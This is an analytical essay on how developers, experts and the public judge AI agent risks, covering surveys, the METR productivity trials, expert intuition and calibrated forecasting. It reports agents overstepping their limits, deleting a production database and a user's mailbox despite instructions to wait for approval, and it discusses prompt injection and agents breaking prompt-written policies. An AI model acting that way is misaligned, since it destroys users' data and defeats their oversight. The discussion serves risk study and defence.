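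The developers mostly noticed risks that were close to the product's purpose. Nineteen mentioned inaccuracy, since an early mistake can spread through an agent's later steps. Sixteen mentioned actions that nobody can explain or trace, 14 mentioned leaks of confidential or personal information, and ten mentioned attacks on the tools and data connected to the agent. Eight worried that the agent would break its policies. The developers paid less attention to wider effects, such as lost jobs.

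Commercial concerns shaped developers' priorities. Developers ranked a risk higher if it threatened the quality of the agent's work (14 of them), its adoption by users (13) or its reliability once released (12). One, whose agent handled credit card questions, said that regulation made hallucinations intolerable. Another said the risk of the agent exploiting users' trust was "much longer along the road map" and put off dealing with it. Safeguards also cost money, and 22 developers mentioned the extra engineering work.

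Ranking risks by their threat to sales is often sensible, because an agent that harms customers is hard to sell. It works less well for harms that customers don't see. A prompt injection that leaves no trace threatens sales less than a slow reply does, at least until someone discovers it.

Fourteen developers also considered how robust they thought their system was. One worried less about hallucinated tool calls, in which an agent uses the wrong tool or gives it the wrong details, because the team's agents "don't hallucinate anymore, especially with the larger models." That developer may be right, but Lee and colleagues interviewed the developers and did not test their agents, so it's unclear from the interviews whose confidence was justified.

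The teams typically defined what an agent could do with "agent policies" written in the prompt. One developer, P26, said that an agent can violate these rules, so "the constraints [to the agent] are not really constraints." Seventeen developers worried that their safeguards were inconsistent. Many of those safeguards used a language model, for example to check another model's answers, so they were also somewhat unpredictable. Nine developers described controls on which data and tools the agent could access, but some of these rules were also only text in a prompt.

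So these developers don't seem to have believed that written rules could block an agent's actions. Many doubted the rules but used them anyway, because the alternatives took time or made the product less useful. One said, "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". They may be more alert than most, since Lee and colleagues recruited people who had already worked on agent risks, and all of them worked for one company. The counts also include only people who raised a subject themselves, so they may miss others who would have agreed if asked.

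### Testing the "user error" explanation

P26, who doubted the constraints, called the agent "just a tool for the office worker" and said that if it works badly, "the office worker is to blame." Another developer, P32, wanted to separate the agent's failures from the user's so that nobody gets fired over an agent's mistake. P26's view is hard to defend when the failure is a broken prompt policy, because the office worker probably didn't write the policy and may not be able to replace it with anything stronger.

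Blaming the user is more reasonable when the user controls the set-up. Yue could probably have given the agent mail access without the right to delete. An experienced engineer would have tried to keep an experimental agent away from a production database. In Krebs on Security (2026), the technology editor James Wilson says he isn't comfortable using such agents without first isolating them, for example in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with strict firewall rules. This justifies some confidence that an agent won't damage the rest of his computer, but it doesn't protect against every harm. Isolation alone wouldn't have saved Yue's email.

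User error also explains some parts of the two accidents better than others. Lemkin could have checked the guide before believing his data was gone, and he has more or less said so. The deletion itself is harder to blame on him. Replit began separating the databases automatically only afterwards, and its chief executive said the deletion should have been impossible. Replit also promoted its service with the story of a manager who had "0 coding skills", and such customers can't be expected to have an engineer's habits.

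As precautions, Yue had tried the agent on a small inbox, told it to wait for approval and removed instructions that might have made it act on its own. OpenClaw's documentation recommends starting with the smallest access that works and widening it "as you gain confidence". Yue did roughly that, but she became confident before the agent was ready for more access.

People also disagree about what to call the accident. Yue called it a rookie mistake, while an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), calls it a malfunction. Both can be true, since a user can be careless with a faulty product.

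*The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, drew a more pessimistic lesson. She argued that if Meta's head of AI safety has problems with an agent, everyone should ask whether these systems have been rigorously tested. That is a fair question, but knowing how to do alignment research is different from knowing how to configure OpenClaw, so Yue's accident is weak evidence that a skilled operator would fail too. Crawford also warned of "accountability laundering", in which companies avoid responsibility by blaming the algorithm, though they could avoid it just as well by blaming the user.

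"User error" is a poor general explanation because it can be made to fit any failure. If Yue had put her rule in a protected file and still lost mail, critics could have said that she should have restricted the agent's access. If she had restricted its access and lost mail through some bug, they could have asked why she had no backup. Someone who reasons this way never has to lower their confidence in agents, because they can blame every accident on the user. A pessimist can make the opposite mistake by attributing every accident-free year to luck.

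The explanation can be tested only if someone defines careful use before the accidents happen. Suppose a company publishes a checklist in January and then follows 1,000 users, who each run 100 sessions. The 200 who follow the checklist have two destructive accidents in 20,000 sessions, or 1 in 10,000. The other 800 have 40 in 80,000, or 1 in 2,000. Careful use goes with one-fifth the risk, but two careful users still lost data. If the company now notices that neither had a backup, which the checklist never mentioned, and moves them to the careless group, careful users will have a perfect record. Reclassifying users this way after every accident would keep that record perfect however the agents behaved.

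Even an honest comparison like this could mislead, because careful people may give their agents easier tasks. A better test would give experts and novices the same tasks on disposable copies of real data, and randomly assign each person either written rules or enforced limits. If experts have fewer accidents with written rules alone, skill in instructing an agent does protect people. If both groups have equally many accidents with written rules and equally few with enforced limits, the protection comes from the limits, which a vendor can provide by default. Participants should also estimate their chance of an accident beforehand, because their confidence is justified only if those who expect fewer accidents have fewer.

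## Surveys of AI users, experts and the public: does liking AI lower judged risk?

If the affect heuristic applies to AI, people who like it should think it both more useful and less dangerous than people who dislike it. The original experiments were about things like cars and chemical plants, but researchers have since asked similar questions about AI.

### Ratings of 71 statements

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academic AI experts, most of whom worked in Germany. Each participant rated 15 statements, drawn at random from a list of 71, about what AI might do within ten years, such as that it "improves our health" or "destroys humanity". Participants used six-point scales to say how likely each development was, how risky it would be for them personally, how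 useful it would be and whether they would consider it positive. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Average judged risk | 19 | 35 |
| Average judged benefit | 15 | −5 |
| Correlation of risk and benefit across statements | −0.53 | −0.52 |
| Correlation of risk and benefit across people | −0.30 | −0.64 |

So the inverse link holds across topics and across people. The correlation across topics is weak evidence for the heuristic, though, because the wording of the statements produces some of it. If a statement says that AI destroys humanity, even someone with no feelings about AI would rate that outcome as harmful and useless. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of topics could have created spurious correlations.

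The correlation across people compares each person's average risk rating with their average benefit rating. Wording affects it less because everyone rated items from the same list. One average accounts for 41% of the variation in the other among the public, but 9% among experts. Because there were so few experts, their true correlation could plausibly be between −0.12 and −0.45. Even −0.45 is weaker than the public's correlation.

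If heavy users resemble these experts, how much they like AI is only loosely related to how risky they think it is. But academics who study AI don't necessarily use agents every day. The experts were also younger than the public, with a median age of 36.5 compared with 51, and more of them were men (78% compared with 48%).

The German public's −0.64 and the −0.12 for the unhurried Australian students measure different things, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean the link is stronger among the public. The students' figure came from comparing their ratings of one item at a time, while each German's score averages 15 ratings, which removes a lot of noise. The German figure describes people's general attitude to AI, so it's a poor guide to how two colleagues will differ over one coding agent.

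It also can't show that the feeling came first. Someone who expects to lose their job to AI has a reason to call it risky and useless, and may dislike it as a result. Nor did participants think for long. The median member of the public finished the whole questionnaire in 9.8 minutes, which leaves less than eight seconds for each of its 75 ratings. Feelings may matter less when an engineer spends an afternoon deciding what an agent may access. (The experts were just as quick, so speed doesn't explain their weaker correlation.)

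Experts were more worried than the public about some uses of AI. They gave higher risk scores to AI that writes news independently (70 against 50) and AI that favors certain groups of people (62 against 38), though they scored self-driving cars at −11, compared with the public's 36. None of the statements was about hallucination or prompt injection. The closest to injection was that criminals will misuse AI, which experts considered more likely and riskier than the public did. Only about 25 experts rated each statement, so these individual scores are rough.

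### Enthusiasm and worry about accuracy

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked more directly about false information. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports Pew's surveys of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts, conducted in the second half of 2024. Pew drew the experts from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. "Highly concerned" in the table means extremely or very concerned.

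| | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |

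The experts were much less worried than the public about jobs, but about equally worried about inaccurate information. Enthusiasm therefore doesn't seem to lower every judged risk by a similar amount. This is the best sign in either survey that people can be enthusiastic about AI without playing down hallucination. Perhaps the experts had seen enough false output by 2024 that liking AI made little difference to how they judged this risk.

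This is a fairly weak sign, because a comparison of group averages can hide a link within each group. If 60% of the excited experts and 79% of the others were highly concerned about inaccurate information, the overall figure would still be 70%, even though excitement went with less concern. Some people may also have thought of deliberate propaganda when asked about "inaccurate information from AI", and how concerned people are about something doesn't show how often they think it happens.

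As with the toxicologists, experts' views differed by employer. Pew found that 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The gap between men and women was larger on a different question, with 63% of male experts and 36% of female experts expecting AI to have a positive effect on the country. A study that attributes a difference between laboratory staff and outsiders to their employers would therefore need to check the proportion of men and women in each group.

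### Hopes and fears in the same people

For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic invited everyone with an account for its Claude chatbot to be interviewed by a version of Claude. Over one week in December 2025, 80,508 people took part. Claude then labelled each transcript for whether the person discussed each of five benefits of AI, such as learning, and whether they discussed the matching harm, such as the loss of thinking skills.

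People who mentioned a benefit of AI were more likely to also mention its matching harm, with an average correlation of +0.25. Anthropic concluded that hope and alarm coexist in the same people rather than dividing them into camps.

In one pair, the benefit was better decisions and the harm was unreliability, which includes hallucination. This was the only pair in which more people discussed the harm (37% of participants) than the benefit (22%). Of those who discussed unreliability, 79% had seen it first-hand. When the interviewer asked how AI might develop against people's wishes, unreliability was the most common answer, at 26.7%. One researcher described a long hallucination in which the answers were "internally consistent, confident, and wrong in subtle but compounding ways".

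If the average correlation applied to praise for AI's help with decisions and complaints about its unreliability, about 131 of every 1,000 participants would mention both, compared with 81 if the two were unrelated. About 60% of those who praised the help would also complain about unreliability, compared with 31% of everyone else. Lawyers fit this pattern well. Nearly half had encountered unreliability first-hand, yet they also reported the highest rate of actual benefit to their decisions.

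This counts against the idea that users see only AI's benefits or only its problems. It is weaker evidence against the affect heuristic, which is about how large people judge a risk to be, not whether they mention it. For example, two lawyers might each describe an invented citation and a contract that AI helped them understand. If the lawyer who likes AI calls the citation a nuisance and the other calls it a scandal, their feelings may well be shaping their judgments, but Claude would label both interviews the same way.

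People who use AI for more things also have more to say about both its benefits and its risks. Anthropic notes that the overlap was much greater for some pairs of benefits and risks than for others, so the structure of the interview can't explain all of it. People's experience could, since someone who never asks AI for emotional support has little reason to discuss either its comfort or the danger of depending on it. All the participants had also found Claude useful enough to keep using. Even in this group, fears were related to feelings about AI, since concern about jobs and the economy was the strongest predictor of a person's overall sentiment toward it.

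In a follow-up analysis of the same interviews, Anthropic found that the people whose work AI had sped up the most were more worried about losing jobs to it. Wu and colleagues cite a similar finding that frequent users of AI programming tools trusted the tools more but were also more afraid for their jobs. An AI that can do more of someone's work is both more useful to them and more of a threat. These users evidently noticed both, so if liking AI made them feel safer, it didn't keep them from seeing an obvious danger.

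### What developers mean by trust

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, received 30,903 responses to its yearly survey, *Developer Survey 2026* (2026). About 14,400 respondents answered the questions on AI, and 62% of them had a favorable view of using AI tools. Among daily users the figure was 71%, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). Daily use may make people like the tools, but people who dislike a tool also tend not to use it every day.

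The survey also asked developers how far they trust what AI tools and agents produce for their work. The most common answer, at 48%, was "I trust it when I can easily verify the output". Sixteen percent trusted AI for many tasks but not for important work decisions, and another 16% trusted it only for low-risk tasks. While 6.6% trusted it for many tasks including important decisions, 12% didn't trust it for most work tasks.

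Stack Overflow's surveys can't show whether trust in AI rose or fell between 2025 and 2026, because the question changed. Stack Overflow reports a rise from 31% to more than 87%, counting all but the last of these groups as having some trust in AI. But the 2025 survey measured trust in the accuracy of AI output, which 46% of developers distrusted, according to ADTmag (2026). A developer who distrusts AI output, and therefore checks every line, could honestly choose the most popular answer from 2026. If we count only those who trust AI for many tasks, the 2026 figure is 23%, and trust seems to have fallen.

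The survey shows that developers can like AI without trusting it with important decisions. Of those surveyed, 8,949 had a favorable view of AI and 949 trusted it with such decisions. Even if all 949 were among those who liked AI, about nine in ten developers who liked it didn't trust it that much. The affect heuristic could still influence trust, because it predicts only that people who like AI trust it more than critics do, and these totals don't compare the two groups.

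Developers also seem to use AI mostly where they can check its work. When they program with AI, 67% use it to write code in areas they already know, while 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. Working this way is a sensible guard against hallucination but helps less with prompt injection, because a developer can verify the finished code without noticing what else the agent did.

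Wu and colleagues mention an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. Liking the assistant could cause this misjudgment, but so could feeling in control or not knowing what a security flaw looks like.

Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, studied how much independence developers would give AI. They emailed 8,000 Microsoft developers and got 448 usable responses (5.6%). Participants described in their own words what they did and didn't want AI to do in their work. The researchers sorted 1,535 of these answers onto a five-level scale, from no role for AI to AI that decides and acts by itself.

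Most developers accepted AI that produces work under their oversight. Developers with more AI experience or more tolerance for risk accepted more autonomy. Those who felt accountable for a task were less willing to let AI act on their behalf.

The link with experience could arise because familiarity makes people relax, because experienced developers know better which jobs AI does well, or because people who want to delegate gain more experience of it. Tolerance for risk is separate from judged risk. Two developers can agree that an agent will damage one project in 1,000 and still disagree about whether to use it, because one minds that risk less.

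Choudhuri and colleagues asked developers what AI should do rather than what it can do. Acceptance was lowest for design, work with other people and work that developers saw as part of their identity. A developer can want to keep mentoring junior colleagues without expecting prompt injection to remain unsolved. The survey therefore helps explain why developers set up the same agent differently, but it doesn't measure how dangerous they think the agent is.

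### The missing test

No published study appears to have measured familiarity, perceived control or liking together with beliefs about whether hallucination or prompt injection can be solved, though two studies from 2026 come close.

In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026), 1,256 people used versions of a financial AI adviser that differed in how human they seemed. People who found the adviser more human trusted it more, both emotionally and in its competence, and this trust was in turn associated with seeing less risk in following its advice. Among people who knew a lot about finance, however, a more human adviser was associated with higher perceived risk, which suggests that expertise can reverse the effect of a friendly design. The researchers varied the adviser's design but did not vary trust directly, so trust may not have caused the change in perceived risk.

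Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, gave 960 Americans scenarios illustrating 12 kinds of failure by a fictional chatbot. Awareness of hallucination was widespread. Li and colleagues left out vulnerability to adversarial prompts, the category closest to prompt injection, because it overlapped with other categories. They also asked how likely participants thought the failures were, which is a different question from whether the failures can be fixed.

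A direct test would need separate questions for each meaning of "fixable", with numbers for answers wherever possible. The questions might look like this.

| Meaning of "fixable" | Hallucination | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Rare enough in ordinary use | In two years, how many of 1,000 everyday answers will contain a false statement? How many would you accept? | In two years, how many of 100,000 ordinary agent sessions will an attacker hijack? How many would you accept? |
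| Impossible even for a determined attacker | How likely is it that a developer will be able to guarantee a model that never states a falsehood? | How likely is it that a skilled team will fail to hijack this agent in a month? |
| Harmless because of containment | Of 100 false statements, how many will get past the checks where you work? | If someone hijacks this agent, how likely are they to get a password from your computer? |

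The pairs of questions in the first row separate what people expect from what they will tolerate. If an optimist and a pessimist both expect 20 hijacked sessions but one would tolerate 50 and the other none, no further evidence about the rate will make them agree.

The study would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation *r*, researchers need roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² / r²

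participants. For the −0.12 found among the Australian students, that is about 540 people, while the −0.30 among the German survey's experts would need fewer than 90. Ideally there would be 550 developers, 550 people who attack agents and 550 laboratory employees. That may be unrealistic, since even the public competition to hijack agents drew only 464 participants, so the main analysis might have to combine the groups and adjust for people's roles.

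Participants would first say how good or bad they feel about a particular agent, and how far they think their own skill could prevent harm from it. Usage logs would measure their familiarity with the agent more reliably than their memory would. The researchers should also record participants' employers and any failures they have seen, and measure their tolerance for risk and enthusiasm for technology. *AI Where It Matters* (2025), another survey of Microsoft developers, used an existing questionnaire to measure risk tolerance and enthusiasm for technology.

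Everyone would then answer the questions in the table, read the same file of failed and successful attacks, and answer again. Any remaining differences in their answers that correlate with liking, familiarity or control would support the psychological explanation. But liking could also correlate with the answers because people like tools they have good reason to think safe.

To deal with that, the researchers could change how much people like the agent. A random third of participants would learn that the next version is twice as fast, another third that it is half as fast, and the rest would learn nothing about its speed. All would learn that the new version did exactly as well as the old one on security tests. If the affect heuristic applies, good news about speed should lower estimates of hijacking risk and bad news should raise them. Including both kinds of news would test whether feelings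 can make people too gloomy as well as too relaxed.

The researchers should say in advance what would refute the hypothesis. They could reasonably reject it if, after everyone has read the file, the correlations of liking, familiarity and control with the hijacking estimate are all between -0.1 and 0.1, and the news about speed changes how much people like the agent without changing their estimates. With 1,650 participants, the margin of error on a correlation near zero is about 0.05, so chance would be an unlikely explanation for such a result. If the results supported only the role of liking, the researchers should keep the affect heuristic but reject the claims about familiarity and control.

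Someone would also have to audit real sessions two years later and compare the number of hijackings with everyone's first estimates to see whose were accurate. The most accurate forecast might come from a person whose estimate rose and fell with the news about speed.

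## When practitioner intuition should count in safety decisions

An audit of that kind would take two years. A company deciding this month whether to let an agent answer its customers' email will ask its own engineers instead, and they will answer partly from intuition, meaning quick judgments made without deliberate reasoning. Their intuition deserves a lot of weight on some questions about agents and almost none on others. Research on expertise offers a fairly good way to tell these questions apart.

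### Two conditions for trusting intuition

As a young man, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure of how each would turn out. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt certain about them. Gary Klein, also a psychologist, studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined it playing out and went ahead if they saw no problem, generally with good results. Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they found that they agreed on most of it and that their sharpest differences were emotional.

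"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) treats intuition as a form of recognition. Something in the situation reminds the expert of a pattern in memory, and the memory supplies the answer. This works only if the environment contains observable cues that are reliably related to what happens next, and if the person has learned those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. A burning building usually gives signs before it collapses, and a commander who has attended many fires has had the chance to learn them. A trader can't learn to predict a share price this way, because the price already reflects any public sign that it will rise.

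Stable cues don't make every judgment correct. Good poker players lose plenty of hands, but their bets pay off in the long run.

A person's confidence is weak evidence of whether these conditions hold. According to Kahneman and Klein, people tend to feel confident when their information fits together well, even if it is flimsy. They also note that most professionals are skilled at only some parts of their job. Auditors may be good at checking unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. So whether someone is an expert on AI agents is too broad a question to be useful.

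The psychologist Robin Hogarth called learning environments kind or wicked depending on their feedback. A blog post, *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015), gives his example of meteorologists, who work in a kind environment because they know a lot about how weather develops and soon find out whether their forecasts were right. In a wicked environment, feedback is missing or misleading. Hogarth's best-known case is an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to predict which patients were about to develop typhoid. The doctor examined patients by feeling their tongues, without washing hands in between, and so infected them.

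Hogarth and two colleagues later described the same distinction by comparing the setting in which people learn with the setting in which they apply what they learned. The environment is kind if the two match closely. Summer Yue learned to trust an agent on a toy inbox and then used it on a real one, which was different in the way that mattered. Developers have the same problem when they rely on ordinary sessions to judge how an agent will behave under attack. In *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, Brooker (2019) advises engineers to build systems that give their operators better feedback.

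Pessimists can also draw the wrong lessons from wicked environments, where feedback is missing or misleading. A manager who bans agents from accessing customer data will see no agent leak that data, and may take this as proof that the ban was necessary, even though the result would have been the same if the ban had been unnecessary.

### Four judgments about AI

Heavy users make many different judgments about AI, and these four meet the conditions to very different degrees.

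| Judgment | Stable cues? | Prompt, accurate feedback? | Does intuition pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| This code is wrong | Mostly | Yes for ordinary bugs, rarely for security flaws | Yes, except on security |
| This model invents citations | Yes, until the model changes | Only for people who look the citations up | Yes, for people who check |
| This agent can be hijacked | Some | Yes for attackers, almost none for users | Only when an attacker says it can |
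| This flaw will be solved within two years | Few | No | No |

An experienced programmer who feels that something is off in a function has usually seen thousands of similar functions and soon found out which of them failed. The fire commander's situation is similar. Programmers get less of this feedback about security flaws, which can sit unnoticed in working code for years.

Citations are an even easier case, since a lawyer can look up a precedent in a minute and get a plain answer. After a few hundred checks, the lawyer may well sense which citations a model is likely to have made up. Fire behaves as it did ten years ago, but a new model may make different mistakes, so even good intuition about models goes out of date. Developers have also had little time with any one agent. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed 349 technical workers early in 2026. Respondents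 had been programming for 12 years on average but had used coding agents for only seven months.

People who attack agents for a living learn within minutes whether an attempt worked, so their sense that they could break into a particular agent deserves to be taken seriously. The company can also check it easily by asking them to try. An intuition that nobody could break in shouldn't count, whoever holds it, because it is shown to be wrong only when someone succeeds and someone else notices.

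The two-year forecast fails most clearly. Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, so even someone who has followed the problem since then has had time to make and check only two such forecasts in a row, which is too few to learn from. Kahneman and Klein thought long-term political forecasting was impossible, partly because the psychologist Philip Tetlock had found that experts did no better at it than ordinary newspaper readers. AI may be somewhat more predictable than politics, because capabilities have followed trends, but we can't use a trend in test scores to predict when a flaw will be gone.

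### What developers believed about their own speed

The best-known test of developers' judgment about AI looked at speed, not safety. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks from open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each of the 246 tasks to allow or prohibit AI use.

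Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their task time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that the reduction had been 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI.

Suppose a task would take an hour without AI. At the trial's average, it would take 71 minutes with AI. A developer who then believed that AI had saved 20% of the time must have thought the task would have taken 89 minutes without it. The developer knew roughly how long the task had taken, but couldn't observe how long it would have taken without AI, because nobody does the same task twice. These developers were expert programmers, but they had never had accurate feedback on how much time AI saved them, so their error is what Kahneman and Klein would lead us to expect. Safeguards are hard to judge for the same reason, since an engineer who installs one can't observe how the same year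 would have gone without it.

Outside experts made less accurate forecasts than the developers. Economics specialists predicted a saving of 39% and machine learning specialists predicted 38%, missing the measured result by 58 and 57 percentage points respectively. The developers' own forecast missed by 43 points.

The developers in the first trial mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now outdated, on large, mature projects that they already knew very well. Becker and colleagues warned against concluding that AI was useless elsewhere or would keep slowing developers down in this setting. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and reported the results in February (METR, 2026). Ten developers from the first trial now finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits finished in 4% less. Both estimates are compatible with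 no effect, since the plausible range runs from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group, and from 15% less to 9% more for the second.

METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. METR concluded that AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. If so, the belief that AI saves time, which was wrong for the developers in the first trial, may have become right without anyone getting better feedback.

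People still seem to overestimate how much they gain. In METR's survey, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have learned from the first trial how unreliable such impressions are, or they may have overcorrected. METR leans weakly toward the first explanation.

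More recent measurements leave little doubt that the tools have improved. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training program. Those randomly assigned to Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This was a pilot, and it compared two models, so it doesn't measure the gain over working without AI. Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) used records from 718 firms and found that both AI assistants and agents raised coding productivity. With agents, however, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision, so firms' output rose by less. A programmer can therefore be right that coding is faster but misjudge how much faster the company ships software.

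### Forecasts of AI progress

Developers overestimated AI in METR's first trial, but most groups of forecasters have underestimated AI progress, so discounting everyone's enthusiasm by a standard amount wouldn't work. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly.

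Some of the forecasts were far off. Todd, who was more bullish than most forecasters, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

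So knowledge of the field helped, contrary to what Tetlock found in politics, but not enough to make the experts accurate. Superforecasters are very good at one kind of question, but that skill apparently didn't carry over to this one.

The scorecard is weaker evidence than the number of questions suggests, because the questions all cover the same 18 months. Progress was unusually fast then, so anyone who habitually guessed high would look wise. The same forecasters might do badly in a slow period. Most of them did correctly expect no large effect on employment or GDP yet, and a general rule of "faster than you think" would have got that wrong.

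Company leaders were nearly right about AI's capabilities, but that is not a good reason to trust them about its flaws. A model that solves a famous mathematics problem may still obey an instruction hidden in an email. Todd's examples of nearly correct predictions are about how much AI can do, how much money it makes and how it affects the economy. On flaws, Reid Hoffman wrongly predicted in 2023 that hallucination would be fixed within three months.

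### Asking better questions and scoring the answers

Asking practitioners whether an agent is safe invites them to answer from a general impression. A company can learn more by asking how often the agent will fail in ordinary use, how much harm the worst failure would do, and what would limit the damage. It's better to give the most weight on each question to whoever has had feedback on it. A developer might say that the agent makes one serious mistake in 2,000 sessions, a hired attacker might say that they could hijack it in a week, and the engineer who configured it might say that a hijacker could reach only a test database. All three could be right, and the company would learn much more from their separate answers than from averaging their votes on whether the agent is safe.

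When experts give different numbers for the same quantity, the company can test them on questions whose answers it already knows. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for this in the 1980s, and analysts have since used it for nuclear safety, volcanoes and disease. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If the expert is well calibrated, about nine out of ten true answers should fall between the low and high values, split evenly around the middle one, and the tenth should be equally likely to fall below the low value or above the high one.

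Here are two invented experts.

| Where the true answer fell | Expected | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the low value | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Between low and middle | 4.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Between middle and high | 4.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Above the high value | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Calibration score | | 0.83 | 0.008 |

To get the score, the analyst calculates

2 × Σ observed × ln(observed/expected)

over the four rows, which gives 0.9 for A and 11.8 for B (an empty row adds nothing). The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least that high by bad luck. B was surprised on the high side four times in ten, which luck would explain less than 1% of the time.

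Experts could get a good calibration score by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies that score by a measure of how narrow the ranges are. The product is the expert's weight in the final estimate, except that anyone whose calibration score falls below a cut-off gets no weight. With a cut-off of 0.05, B's opinion wouldn't count, however senior or confident B was.

For agents, good test questions could come from security tests that a laboratory has finished but not published. For example, experts could estimate how many of 500 new attacks worked against the latest model, or how many the classifier missed. The answers already exist, so scoring takes an afternoon instead of two years. But the method only helps if the test questions resemble the real one. An expert who predicts test results well may know nothing about how many criminals will attack a particular company.

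AI itself could supply another forecast. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by an average of 0.26 points a question in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, a gap so small that it could easily be chance. But *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions, which ask how one event would change the odds of another, among the remaining challenges. Safety decisions depend on such questions, because the company needs to know how likely a breach is with and without the safeguard.

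### Creating the feedback that practitioners lack

A company can also give people better feedback by showing them failures they would otherwise miss. The most direct way is to pay outsiders to attack the agent and show the results to everyone whose judgment the company relies on.

Outside testing has limits of its own. METR staff spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, but their figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the benchmarks. Few outsiders have had that much access to a leading laboratory. Yet in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), readers learn that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had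 found most informative. METR had at least secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had done this, and whether any finding depended heavily on what was missing. Anyone who commissions a security test could ask for the same terms. Comparing products would still be difficult, because, as Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) notes, many problems in agent security have no standard tests. (The Forum is an industry body that leading AI developers set up.)

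Near misses supply feedback without waiting for a disaster. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system in which American pilots and air traffic controllers report events that almost went wrong, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who report honest mistakes. With agents, a near miss would be a case in which the model obeyed a planted instruction and something else stopped the harm. Suppose a company had no breaches last year, but its logs show 12 occasions on which a hijacked agent tried to send data out and a network rule blocked it. If tests show that the rule fails once in 200 attempts, the company should expect

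12 × 1/200 = 0.06

breaches a year, or one every 17 years or so. The estimate is rough, and it will be too low if attackers learn to look for the gap in the rule. But "no breaches so far" would have given the company nothing to calculate with.

Where nobody's judgment is reliable yet, a company can give an agent access in stages. An email agent might spend its first month drafting replies for staff to send, then reply to existing customers by itself, and later issue refunds of up to $50. The company should write down beforehand what evidence each stage requires. For example, it might audit 500 drafts before the agent sends its own replies, and hire people to attack the agent before it handles money. Months without a known problem shouldn't be enough to move the agent to the next stage, and the company should move it back a stage whenever the model changes.

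The Frontier Model Forum describes a faster version, in which an agent receives a permission only for the task that needs it and loses it immediately afterwards. The Forum acknowledges that this would be tiresome for daily jobs, such as updating a calendar from an inbox. It also recommends asking for confirmation before irreversible actions, but warns that prompts people click through may create an "illusion of oversight". Developers seem to want limits of this kind. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents with bounded reach, observable actions or reversible effects.

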